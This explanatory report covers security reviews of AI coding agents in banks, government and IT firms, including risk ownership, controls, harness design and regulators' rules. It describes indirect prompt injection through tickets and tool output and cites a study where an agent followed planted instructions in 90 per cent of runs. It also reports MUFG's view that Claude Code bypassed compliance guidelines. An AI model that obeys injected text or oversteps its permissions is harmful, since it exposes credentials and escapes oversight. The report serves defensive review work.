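# Security review of AI coding assistants in banks, government and large IT organisations

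## What a security review decides and what coding agents can do

In a security review, an organisation decides whether to give a new tool, supplier or system access to its data and code. Banks, public bodies and large IT companies usually carry one out before staff may install software that interacts with live systems. The reviewers ask what the tool can reach, what limits it, and what evidence shows that the limits work. One named person then accepts or refuses the remaining risk.

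AI coding assistants, meaning any AI tools that help people write, change or review software, are now common enough that most banks, government bodies and large IT organisations have to review them. *Generative AI in Software Development* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large border and justice IT systems, cites survey data in which at least 85 per cent of developers used these tools regularly in 2025. Older tools only completed code as the developer typed. The newest kind, coding agents, can run commands, edit files and open change requests (proposals to merge new code into the team's shared copy) by themselves. A reviewer therefore needs to know what an agent could do to everything within its reach, as well as where the code goes, which is the main concern with a completion tool.

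### The people in the review and the answers they can give

The team that wants the tool first describes what it is for, which code and data it will touch and who will use it. Security staff examine and test the technical limits on the tool. Supplier-risk staff review the supplier's contract terms, its certificates and the other firms it depends on. Internal auditors usually come in later to check whether the organisation followed its own procedure and whether the limits worked.

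The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, calls this division of labour the Three Lines Model. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, from the advisory firm CRI, summarises the current version: operational managers own and manage risk in their daily work, specialised risk functions form a second line, and internal audit has a separate role. According to IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position*, auditors may help with risk management, but they keep their independence and do not take on management's responsibilities. An auditor can therefore criticise the review of a coding agent but cannot sign it.

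The owner of the risk signs for it. In the Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote and federal agencies must follow, this person is called the authorizing official. NIST (2021) states in its guidance on the authorisation step that only this official can accept a risk and that the official cannot delegate the decision. The system's owner cannot hold the role because of the conflict of interest. At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer holds it. The full framework, which NIST published in 2018, also allows a senior business executive to hold it. A bank that followed these rules could have the head of its payments business sign for a payments tool, but not the manager who runs the tool.

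NIST warns that such officials can have a narrow view. Ten teams might each accept a small risk from the same agent without anyone accepting the total risk. The framework therefore also provides for a "risk executive (function)", a person or group that considers risk across the whole organisation.

The review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Under the NIST framework almost every approval has conditions, because an authorisation to operate comes with terms and either an end date or a set frequency of re-examination. The official can limit the number of users, restrict the hours of use, require extra logging or switch off functions. A coding agent might be approved for ten named developers and one repository (the shared store of source code) for three months. The official refuses when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, and a system that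 is already running must then stop. After a refusal, the system owner usually has to fix the problems, and the official or a representative helps plan the corrections. The official can also withdraw an approval later if the team breaks its terms.

Some changes reopen the decision. NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application and changes to the security controls, the types of information the system handles or the supply chain, if they are likely to affect security. Suppliers of coding agents often update both the program and the model behind it, sometimes without the customer doing anything, so it helps reviewers to decide in advance which updates will reopen the decision.

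### Controls and the evidence that they work

Most conditions in an approval are controls, which are testable measures that prevent, detect or correct a specified harm. One example is a rule in the code-hosting service that blocks every merge until a second developer has approved it. An instruction to "be careful with production data" is not a control, because nobody can test it.

That merge rule is a preventive control, which stops an action before it happens. A nightly script that lists any merges without a second approval is a detective control, which reveals the action afterwards. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says US federal managers should give priority to preventive controls. This matters for payment software because a nightly script may find faulty code only after the code has moved money.

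Financial auditors have precise terms for whether a control works, and these apply well to software. In *AS 2201*, the standard on financial controls from the US audit regulator PCAOB, design effectiveness means that a control would meet its aim if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that the control does run as designed and that the people operating it have the necessary authority and competence. The merge rule has a design fault if a developer can approve their own change from a second account. It has an operating fault if the design is sound but an administrator switched the rule off during an outage and left it off for two weeks.

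PCAOB also ranks testing methods by how much evidence they provide. Asking staff about a control provides the least and is never enough on its own to show that the control is effective. Observing the work provides more, inspecting the records provides more still, and performing the control again independently provides the most. For the merge rule, this means trying to merge an unapproved change and checking that the service blocks it. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and riskier controls need more evidence.

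A newly requested agent rates poorly on that scale because, on the day of the review, its controls have been designed but have no operating history in that organisation. Short approvals help with this. NIST lets an official authorise a system for just long enough to test it in live conditions, before every control is fully in place.

Even when the merge rule works perfectly, two developers can approve each other's changes without properly checking them, and a tired reviewer can miss an error. The risk that remains after controls is called residual risk, and the risk owner decides whether to accept it. NIST treats some residual risk as unavoidable and wants organisations to record and monitor the risks they accept.

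### Four kinds of coding assistant

eu-LISA sorts the market into three tiers: assistants inside an existing editor, such as GitHub Copilot; editors built around a model, such as Cursor; and autonomous agents, such as Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. For a security review, the place where the tool runs matters more than the tier. Claude Code works through the command line, typically on the developer's own machine, while Devin can run in an isolated cloud environment. They share a tier and need quite different reviews. Sorting by location and reach gives four kinds.

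| Kind | Where it runs | What it reads | What it can change | What leaves the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | In the developer's editor | The current file, often other open files | Nothing until the developer accepts a suggestion | Code around the cursor |
| Editor agent | In the developer's editor | The whole project, often through a search index | Many files at once, and more if it may run commands | Prompts, code excerpts, sometimes index data |
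| Terminal agent | On the developer's machine, under the developer's account | Any file the account can open, and the output of commands | Anything the account can change, on the machine or over the network | Prompts, file contents, command output, and whatever its commands send out |
| Hosted agent | On a cloud machine, usually the supplier's | A copy of the repository and any connected service | Its own copy, then a branch or change request in the real repository | The repository copy, the task and the logs |

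The last column assumes that the model runs on the supplier's servers, as it usually does even when the assistant runs on a laptop. A terminal agent runs on the user's machine but sends the text it works on to the supplier with every call to the model, so it is misleading to call the agent "local", as people sometimes do. Most suppliers let business customers keep their code out of model training, but eu-LISA cautions that logs for debugging and quality checks can contain prompts and code snippets, and that suppliers may store some of them and later train on them.

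An organisation can keep all its data in-house by running a model on its own hardware. It then has to buy the graphics processors, is mostly limited to open-source models, and is responsible for security and any incidents.

A product's name is a poor guide to what the product can do. GitHub Copilot began by completing lines of code and now also offers an agent mode in the editor and a hosted agent. If reviewers approve "Copilot" without specifying which features they mean, the approval may cover tools they never examined.

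### One turn of the agent loop

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The model receives text and produces text. The harness is the conventional software around it, which assembles the text, runs the commands and applies whatever limits exist. When a developer asks a terminal agent to repair a failing test, one turn goes roughly like this:

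1. The developer types the task: find out why the test fails and fix it.
2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It includes the supplier's standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools, and often instruction files that the harness finds in the repository.
3. The harness sends the context to the model. With a supplier-hosted model, data leaves the organisation at this point.
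4. The model returns a proposed tool call, for example a request to run the test suite. So far this is only text, and nothing on the laptop has changed.
5. The harness checks the proposal against its permission rules and either allows it, asks the developer or refuses.
6. The harness executes the command, with the rights of the account it runs under.
7. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to step 3. The loop ends when the model proposes no further action or the harness reaches a limit.

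Products differ widely at step 5. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, limits cost and the number of steps but has no other safety mechanism. Codex CLI combines policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox (an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach) for each of three operating systems. A reviewer has to look at the harness and its settings, because they can't be inferred from the model's name.

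Untrusted text, meaning text that someone outside the team could have written or altered, enters at steps 2 and 7. At step 2 it may sit in a code comment, a project's documentation or a ticket that the developer pasted into the task. At step 7 it arrives in whatever a command returns, such as an error message, a web page or the description of a downloaded package. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model in this way.

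The model receives the developer's request and the stranger's text in one context, both in ordinary language, and cannot reliably tell which one has authority. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an AI system's input that makes the system follow someone else's instructions. Security writers call it indirect when the text arrives through a file, tool or web page instead of through the user. The permission check at step 5 may not catch it, because the resulting command may look like any other.

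In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, tested how readily this happens. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a command line and web requests, and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with them. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90 per cent of runs. In another scenario, which involved no attacker, it used the command line in 40 per cent of runs for a job that needed only file access. Simple defences, such as filtering the content of files, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. Ten runs of a bare agent on a model that OpenAI has since replaced are weak evidence of the rate in a current product. But they show that the attack needs no software flaw, because every component worked as its makers intended.

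### The payments team's request

At a hypothetical bank, the payments team asks to use a terminal agent to fix an automated test that has started to fail in its payments software. The agent would run on a developer's laptop, under that developer's account, and use a model hosted on the supplier's servers. The executive who heads the payments business owns the risk.

The developer can reach six things from the laptop. The repository holds the code and the failing test, which runs against a test database. The package registry is where the team downloads software components that other people wrote. The ticket system holds bug reports, some with text copied from customers' emails. The laptop also stores cloud credentials, which give access to the bank's accounts with its cloud provider, and a production deployment key, which lets whoever holds it release code to the live payment system.

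The agent would get these six things by starting up on that laptop, without anyone having decided to grant them. Goel calls such inherited access ambient authority and writes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment it runs in and P the privileges available to it. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and the agent can use the excess through its tools, especially when untrusted text can influence what the tools do. In the bank's case, T includes a command line, E is the laptop, and P includes the deployment key. The repair plausibly needs the repository and the test database, and perhaps the registry, but it does not need the key.

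The model also reads untrusted text from the same laptop. When a developer asks it to fix a test, a sentence in a ticket or in a package's documentation could lead it to propose a command that reads the bank's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. The command would run with the developer's rights.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. The payments team can fairly say that repairing a test is low-risk work. The security staff can answer that an agent on this laptop, as it is now set up, would still have broader access than the agencies advise.

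## How banks and public bodies limit coding agents, and why

The security staff at the hypothetical bank would have questions even about a tool that could only read the payments repository, because source code reveals a lot about the organisation that wrote it. Developers leave passwords and access keys in settings files and test scripts. The code contains business logic, such as rules for holding a payment for a fraud check, and a criminal who knew the thresholds could stay under them. Comments and open tickets describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and test data may include real customers' details. The build scripts show how a change gets from a laptop to the live payment system.

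Secrets are the easiest of these to count. *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a search of public GitHub repositories by Apiiro, a software security company, for a settings file that Claude Code creates. When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule in this file. Sometimes the rule is the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, and 1,122 of them, about 1 per cent, held at least one secret. These secrets included 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud service. Half of these repositories had left the file public for at least 217 days. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. A bank keeps its code private, so strangers would not find such a file as easily, but everyone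 with access to the repository could read the password.

A chatbot receives only what someone gives it, so an organisation can limit much of the risk through rules on what staff may paste and a contract on what the supplier may keep. A coding agent opens files itself and acts on what it finds, so a rule about pasting does not cover it. Even if the payments developer never pastes a credential anywhere, the agent could read one from the disk while looking for the cause of the failing test. It could then use the credential, which a chatbot with no tools cannot do.

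### The chatbot bans of 2023

Companies first imposed restrictions to stop employees from pasting internal material into chatbots. In spring 2023, Samsung Electronics banned generative AI tools on company devices after discovering that engineers had uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. *Goldman Sachs Suddenly Goes A.I*, an article from the business site Leaders.com, described Goldman as an exception because it was trying out generative AI to write and test code while other financial institutions were banning ChatGPT. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, called the work a "proof of concept" that was not ready for wider release.

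Software teams were a natural place for regulated firms to start using generative AI. These firms have to make sure that users understand its risks, and *Will generative AI crack the code for bank tech teams?*, from the trade publication Risk.net, notes that coding teams already have a good grasp of algorithms and their limitations. Developers can also run generated code to see whether it fails, while a generated legal opinion is harder to test.

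Organisations then replaced the bans with tools under their own control. Samsung introduced its own family of models in November 2023, including a coding assistant for its developers. By June 2025 Goldman had an in-house assistant that gave staff access to several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and Fortune (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also offered internal tools. An in-house front end lets a bank decide which models staff can use and what it records about their use. This does much to solve the problem of staff pasting sensitive material into chatbots, but much less to limit an agent that runs commands on a laptop.

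### Goldman Sachs takes coding agents back from its traders

In October 2026 Goldman updated its internal guidance to limit Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools largely to engineers. Bloomberg News reported the change on 2 November, and State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) describes that report in detail. Most traders and bankers lost access after months of use, but the "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept it.

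Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and prepare text and graphics. As recently as July, Argenti had praised this "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let an AI write it. Non-technical staff built a first version and handed it to the bank's engineering staff of about 12,000 to improve.

The bank has said little about why it changed course. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Goldman makes certain AI tools available to staff "to determine the best use cases", and that it weighs factors "including productivity and risk management" before deciding who keeps a tool long term. Goldman named no incident, as Heaton points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether something went wrong, the tools cost more than they brought in, or a trial simply ended. The German trade site KIberblick calls the explanation thin and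 suspects that the real trouble lies in rules and training (*Goldman Sachs*, 2026).

State of AI gives its own explanation. Code that an engineer writes with Claude Code usually goes through review, testing and deployment controls before it reaches anything important. Traders without engineering training, however, were running software that writes and executes code on the same machines they used for client information. This explanation fits the exception for strats, who do engineering work as well as trading work. It is still an outsider's inference, and Goldman has not published any findings that a reviewer at another bank could cite.

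The decision was also narrower than a ban on AI or on Anthropic. Goldman's in-house assistant stayed open to the whole firm. Anthropic's engineers had spent six months at the bank helping to build agents for trade accounting and client onboarding, which Goldman's engineering teams run, and Goldman was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's stock market listing. In an earlier restriction unrelated to coding, Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Claude in April 2026, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had never officially supported its models there, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026). That restriction was based on the bankers' location and the terms of the contract, rather than on staff's jobs as in October.

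### What MUFG, BNY and Deutsche Bank chose instead

The Japanese bank MUFG built its own version of Claude Code's harness, the software around the model, because the original was too effective at accessing information and bypassing the bank's security and compliance guidelines, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*. Stu Taylor, who heads AI for MUFG's global markets business outside Japan, says a human stays involved in the use of all the bank's AI tools. In the Japanese version of the story at Risk.net, *MUFG、コンプライアンス対応の「Claude Code」を開発*, Taylor calls Claude Code phenomenal but says public harnesses such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot Workspace are hard to control.

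MUFG's complaint is therefore that the tool is effective in places where it shouldn't be acting. An agent working to make a test pass will try another method when the first is blocked, and a written guideline doesn't block anything. A bank with its own harness can write the permission checks itself and decide when they change, so a supplier's update can't suddenly loosen them. The bank then has to maintain the harness and find its faults. MUFG has been more relaxed about chat. According to an OpenAI customer story, the bank gave employees ChatGPT Enterprise once they had completed compulsory online training.

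BNY, the American custody bank, gives staff broad access to AI agents through Eliza, a platform it governs. Staff can build agents for their own work, and BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* says that both engineers and non-engineers do so. OpenAI (2025) describes the controls in another customer story. Employees must complete training before they can use Eliza. One board reviews the use of data, another reviews each project again before release, and a senior council handles high-impact or unusual cases. At first staff could build agents only for themselves, but certain teams and roles can now share an agent with up to ten colleagues. More advanced agents, which BNY calls "digital employees", have their own identities and access controls.

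By December 2025, 20,000 employees at BNY were building agents and more than 125 AI tools were in production. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on Eliza. BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page also gives a figure of over 400, but that includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection, so it is not a count of agents.

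The contrast in PYMNTS's headline is a little misleading because the two banks made decisions about different things. Goldman restricted outside agents that write and run code, while BNY let staff assemble agents from parts the bank had already approved. Building a client-research agent in Eliza, for example, does not give a sales manager access to a command line on a bank laptop. BNY does have agents that repair code, and Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the bank scoped and monitored each one and made it fully auditable. Most of this evidence comes from BNY or from a company that sells to it, and it describes the design of the controls in some detail but includes no test of whether they worked over time.

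Deutsche Bank's main limit on coding assistants applies at deployment. PYMNTS reports that more than 15,000 of the bank's developers have these assistants. Reeves (2026), who runs the bank's engineering platforms, writes in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking* that developers can use GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, but can never deploy AI-generated code without review and remain accountable for every line. In July 2026 the bank was still preparing for more advanced agents, so its wide rollout is better evidence about assistants that make suggestions than about agents that act on a developer's machine.

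### Public bodies and IT services firms

Governments have acted much as the banks did. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced a pilot of the same product with extra data protections.

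Britain began with a trial of coding assistants. *AI Coding Assistant Trial* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes how more than 1,000 technical staff across the public sector used tools including GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist between November 2024 and February 2025. A trial of this kind limits the number of users and the time, much like the short authorisation that NIST allows for testing a system in live conditions. It also gives the risk owner some local evidence before deciding on longer use. However, these tools worked mainly inside the editor, so good results with them are not enough to decide what a terminal agent may do. For agents, the cyber agencies of Australia and its partners still advise keeping to low-risk tasks.

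Large IT services firms have an additional problem, because much of the code on their machines belongs to their clients. Cognizant, which writes and runs software for other companies, announced in November 2025 that it would make Claude available to up to 350,000 employees. That decision doesn't settle whether a particular client's code may be sent to the model's supplier, since the client may have forbidden it by contract or may itself be a bank with rules to follow. An agent running under the account of a developer who works for two clients might also read one client's code while working on the other's. The firm would need to separate its clients' projects and get permission for each, even if it trusted the tool completely.

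### Four ways to draw the line

These decisions are easier to compare by what they limit than by how strict they sound. The table compares them with the payments team's request.

| Question | Example of a limit | Effect on the payments team's request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the tool? | Goldman allows engineers and strats | The request passes, because a software developer would use the agent |
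| On which code? | An IT services firm allows the code of clients that have agreed | The bank could approve the agent for internal tools and exclude payments software |
| Where does it run? | BNY's staff build agents inside the bank's own platform | The agent could work away from the laptop and the credentials stored there |
| What may it do? | MUFG built its own harness; Deutsche Bank requires review before deployment | The harness could refuse some commands, and the review could stop a bad repair before it goes live |

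A limit on who may use the tool is the easiest to announce and enforce, because an administrator can withdraw licences. It removes the people who are least likely to notice a bad command. It does not reduce the risk for the payments team, whose developer is the sort of person Goldman still allows to use the tool. Engineers are better at judging what an agent does, but an agent they run can often do more damage to software systems. The payments developer's laptop, for example, holds the production deployment key, which a trader's laptop probably does not.

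Deutsche Bank's rule has a different gap. Suppose the agent follows an instruction hidden in a ticket, sends the bank's cloud credentials to an outside address, and then repairs the test correctly. A colleague reviewing the repair would see good code and approve it, because the proposed change may contain no trace of the theft. Review before deployment protects the live system from faulty code, but the bank needs another limit to protect what the agent can reach while it works.

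A reviewer who wants to learn from another bank should therefore ask which of these questions its policy covers. Deutsche Bank and Goldman both let software engineers use AI coding tools, and the payments developer could probably get some form of assistant at either, even though "Deutsche Bank allows coding assistants" and "Goldman restricts them" sound like opposite verdicts.

### The case against refusal

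The most obvious drawback of refusing a coding agent is slower work. KIberblick reports that the affected teams at Goldman have no internal replacement for the tools they lost and that their work has slowed again. The firm-wide assistant can still answer their questions, but it evidently does not replace those tools.

Deutsche Bank has published some figures on its gains. Its developers at first reported saving 1.5 to 2.5 hours a week and, within a year, tenfold gains on a number of specific tasks, according to Reeves. Denis Roux, chief information officer of its investment bank, said work that used to take two years now takes three to six months, but declined to quantify the impact, according to The Star's *AI cuts tech project times from years to months* (2026). Participants in the British government trial estimated that they saved an average of 56 minutes per working day.

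All of these figures rest on what people inside the organisations reported, and people are poor judges of their own speed with AI. In a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown doesn't show how a current one would affect speed. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason for a bank to time its own work, for example by comparing how long similar repairs take with and without the agent. The agent may save an hour or two on a single failing test, but the saving on a backlog of several thousand old tests could be large enough to change the decision.

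Refusing a coding assistant can also lead developers who have got used to one, and then lose it, to turn to a personal account or laptop. Security staff call the unapproved use of AI tools at work shadow AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach, and one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. That figure covers every kind of AI tool, not only coding agents. It shows that unapproved use does harm, but not that a ban on coding agents increases such use. Organisations with no policy at all have shadow AI too.

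The loss of visibility is easier to demonstrate. A bank that approves an agent can set its permissions centrally, collect logs and tell its security team which files to watch, but if the agent officially has no users, nobody has much reason to look. Heaton notes that two widely used free scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 settings files in which Apiiro found secrets, mostly because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. Nobody will think to adjust a scanner for a tool they don't know is in use. Claude Code does set git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the settings file when it first writes it, but that protection applies only on the user's own computer.

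Some people in regulated finance go further and want staff outside technology to write their own software. In Finance Magnates' *Vibe coding in a regulated business* (2026), the broker Exante argues that this will solve more problems than it creates. Exante states this as an opinion and does not measure it, but Goldman's experience up to July gives it some support, because people close to a problem built things that engineers thought worth improving. Heaton suggests a middle course, in which the organisation decides case by case whether people outside the development team may write software, and gives every tool in daily use a named technical owner before it touches client or financial data.

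A bank can refuse to allow a coding agent and enforce that refusal by blocking unapproved programs on the laptops it manages and keeping its most sensitive code on machines that cannot connect to an outside model. These measures will not stop someone from photographing a screen. Staff can also accept a refusal more easily when they have an alternative. If the executive in charge of payments turned down a terminal agent, a developer could still paste a failing test and its error message into a chatbot that the bank already controls. The developer would have to run the tests by hand and copy the results back each time, which is tedious, but the model would have no access to the deployment key.

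## Which rules apply in banking and government

The head of payments at the hypothetical bank can accept a risk only within limits that others have set. Lawmakers, regulators, security agencies, suppliers and clients have all written rules that affect coding agents, though few mention such agents. Depending on the rule, breaking it can lead to a legal order or have no formal consequence, so reviewers need to know how binding each rule is before they call it a requirement.

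### What follows from breaking a rule

US banks must by law tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. The regulators say they will tell banks about their own data breaches within 72 hours, but *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that this promise is in a memo nobody can enforce. The banks' deadline already matters to the payments team. If its agent sent a cloud credential to a stranger who then used it to steal data, the bank would have to report the breach within 36 hours and would need good records to work out what had happened.

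A supervisory expectation is a regulator's description of how a well-run bank behaves. Falling short of it is not in itself an offence, but the supervisor can criticise the bank, ask for a plan to fix the weakness and inspect more often. If the weakness also breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe, the supervisor can use its legal powers.

The bodies that issue voluntary guidance cannot punish anyone for ignoring it, but after an incident, an executive might have to explain to the board why the bank did not follow well-known advice.

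A contract binds only the parties who signed it. An IT services firm that sends a client's code to a model supplier without permission may owe damages or lose the client, even if no regulator objects. Regulators also use contracts to impose requirements on companies they do not supervise, by making banks include certain terms when they buy technology.

### The US model risk guidance leaves out coding agents

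Banks use statistical models to score borrowers, set prices and detect fraud, and a faulty model can cause large losses before anyone notices. US regulators published guidance on this "model risk" in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The OCC's version is Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve's is SR 26-2.

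The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2011 version. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to obtain evidence from vendors about how their models were developed. The new guidance sets no review schedule, and each bank decides how closely to monitor a model based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

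The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not cover coding agents, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Coding agents would fit the guidance badly in any case, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, while a coding agent turns a request into code and commands.

The exclusion covers the agent but not everything the agent might edit. Suppose the payments repository also contains a statistical model that scores transactions for fraud. The guidance applies to that model, whoever changes its code. If the agent altered the scoring formula to make a test pass, it would be changing something the bank's model validators had already checked. Reviewers could prevent this by denying the agent write access to that part of the repository.

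The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. However, Sullivan & Cromwell point to a footnote under which supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather facts and opinions from the industry, and the requests impose no duties. This one was still at the planning stage on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since.

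### The duties that still apply to US banks

Banks are still expected to manage the risks of tools that the guidance excludes. The agencies recommend that banks use their broader risk management to decide on controls for these tools, and Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

Some of these general duties have legal force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), when a national bank violates a safety and soundness standard, the OCC notifies the bank, which must then submit a plan for complying. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or fails in any material respect to carry it out, the OCC may issue an enforceable order.

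The *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* (2023), in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require a bank to involve its board, assess risks to customer information, control those risks and oversee its service providers. The same enforcement procedure applies to these standards, even though they are called guidelines.

Whether the supplier of a coding agent counts as a service provider depends on what the agent can read. An older FDIC guide defines a service provider as any party that may access a bank's customer information through services it provides directly to the bank. If the test database used by a bank's payments team contains only invented customers, the supplier may never receive customer information. But if someone once copied real accounts into the database to reproduce a bug, the agent could send them to the supplier along with the output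 of a failed test. The supplier would then count as a service provider, and the bank would have to oversee it as one. Checking the test data before a trial is therefore a simple way to find out which duties apply.

Regulators have also been asking banks about AI without waiting for new rules. In June 2026 these discussions were written and verbal and "not yet" prescriptive, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026). By October three top US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used technology developed in China, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of supervisors' concerns than of future requirements.

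How hard supervisors press a bank also depends on politics and the bank's size. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, out of concern that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank.

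### What an OCC examiner may ask about an agent

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help bank examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", filling part of the gap left by the April guidance. The term comes from a recent executive order and covers what the government previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary coding assistants. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the others.

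The OCC's framework for bank examiners does not bind banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks would still be unwise to ignore it, because it indicates what their examiners may ask.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, while the sophistication of the technology matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to initiate transactions could present a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The payments team's agent would resemble the transaction agent if it can access the production deployment key, because it could then release code that moves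 money. If it can only edit a copy of the code and propose a repair, it is much closer to the drafting model.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework's sixteen components, several of which closely fit coding agents. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what an agent is and is not for, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. An examiner may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit.

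For the payments team, such a document could fit on one page. The agent may repair automated tests in one repository, and only named developers may start it. It may read that repository, use a test database without customer data and edit a separate branch. It may not deploy code or use production credentials. If it requests anything else, it stops and a developer decides. The security staff would then have a list of limits to build and test.

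The OCC supervises only some US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own AI examination questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026. A bank's reviewers should therefore find out who will examine the bank before deciding which questions to prepare for.

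### Australia's regulator reports what it found inside banks

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which manage pension savings. In late 2025 it examined how some of the largest of these institutions used AI. APRA (2026) published its observations in an April letter to every institution it regulates, so that smaller ones could learn from them.

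This method gives the letter more weight than a survey or a supplier's customer story, because a supervisor can question a bank about controls that outsiders never see. However, APRA does not name the institutions or say how many there were, and it reports results in words such as "many" and "few". Its sample consisted of large institutions, which usually have more security staff than small ones. The letter is therefore good evidence that certain weaknesses exist in well-resourced firms, but a reviewer cannot use it to estimate how common they are across the industry.

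The letter creates no new law, but APRA's existing prudential standards are binding and apply to AI even though they don't mention it. They include CPS 234 on information security and CPS 230 on operational risk and service providers. APRA warns that it will take stronger supervisory action against institutions that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, and will pursue enforcement where appropriate. The US agencies gave their April guidance no comparable backing.

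Some of APRA's expectations apply directly to the payments team's request. The bank should keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses, make someone responsible for each throughout its life, and assess their security before deployment and regularly afterwards. It should test AI-generated code thoroughly and have controls over agents' workflows. APRA also found weaknesses in supplier contracts, preventive controls and release management.

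APRA and the OCC take compatible positions on AI risk, although they seem to disagree. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, which affects where a bank records the risk, but it accepts that AI can amplify the familiar kinds. APRA criticises institutions for treating AI risk as "just another technology" because it is concerned that they leave their old controls unchanged. The payments bank could record an agent's stolen credential as an ordinary cyber risk and still need new controls, because its existing ones assume that a person is typing the commands.

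### The European Union, Britain and Singapore

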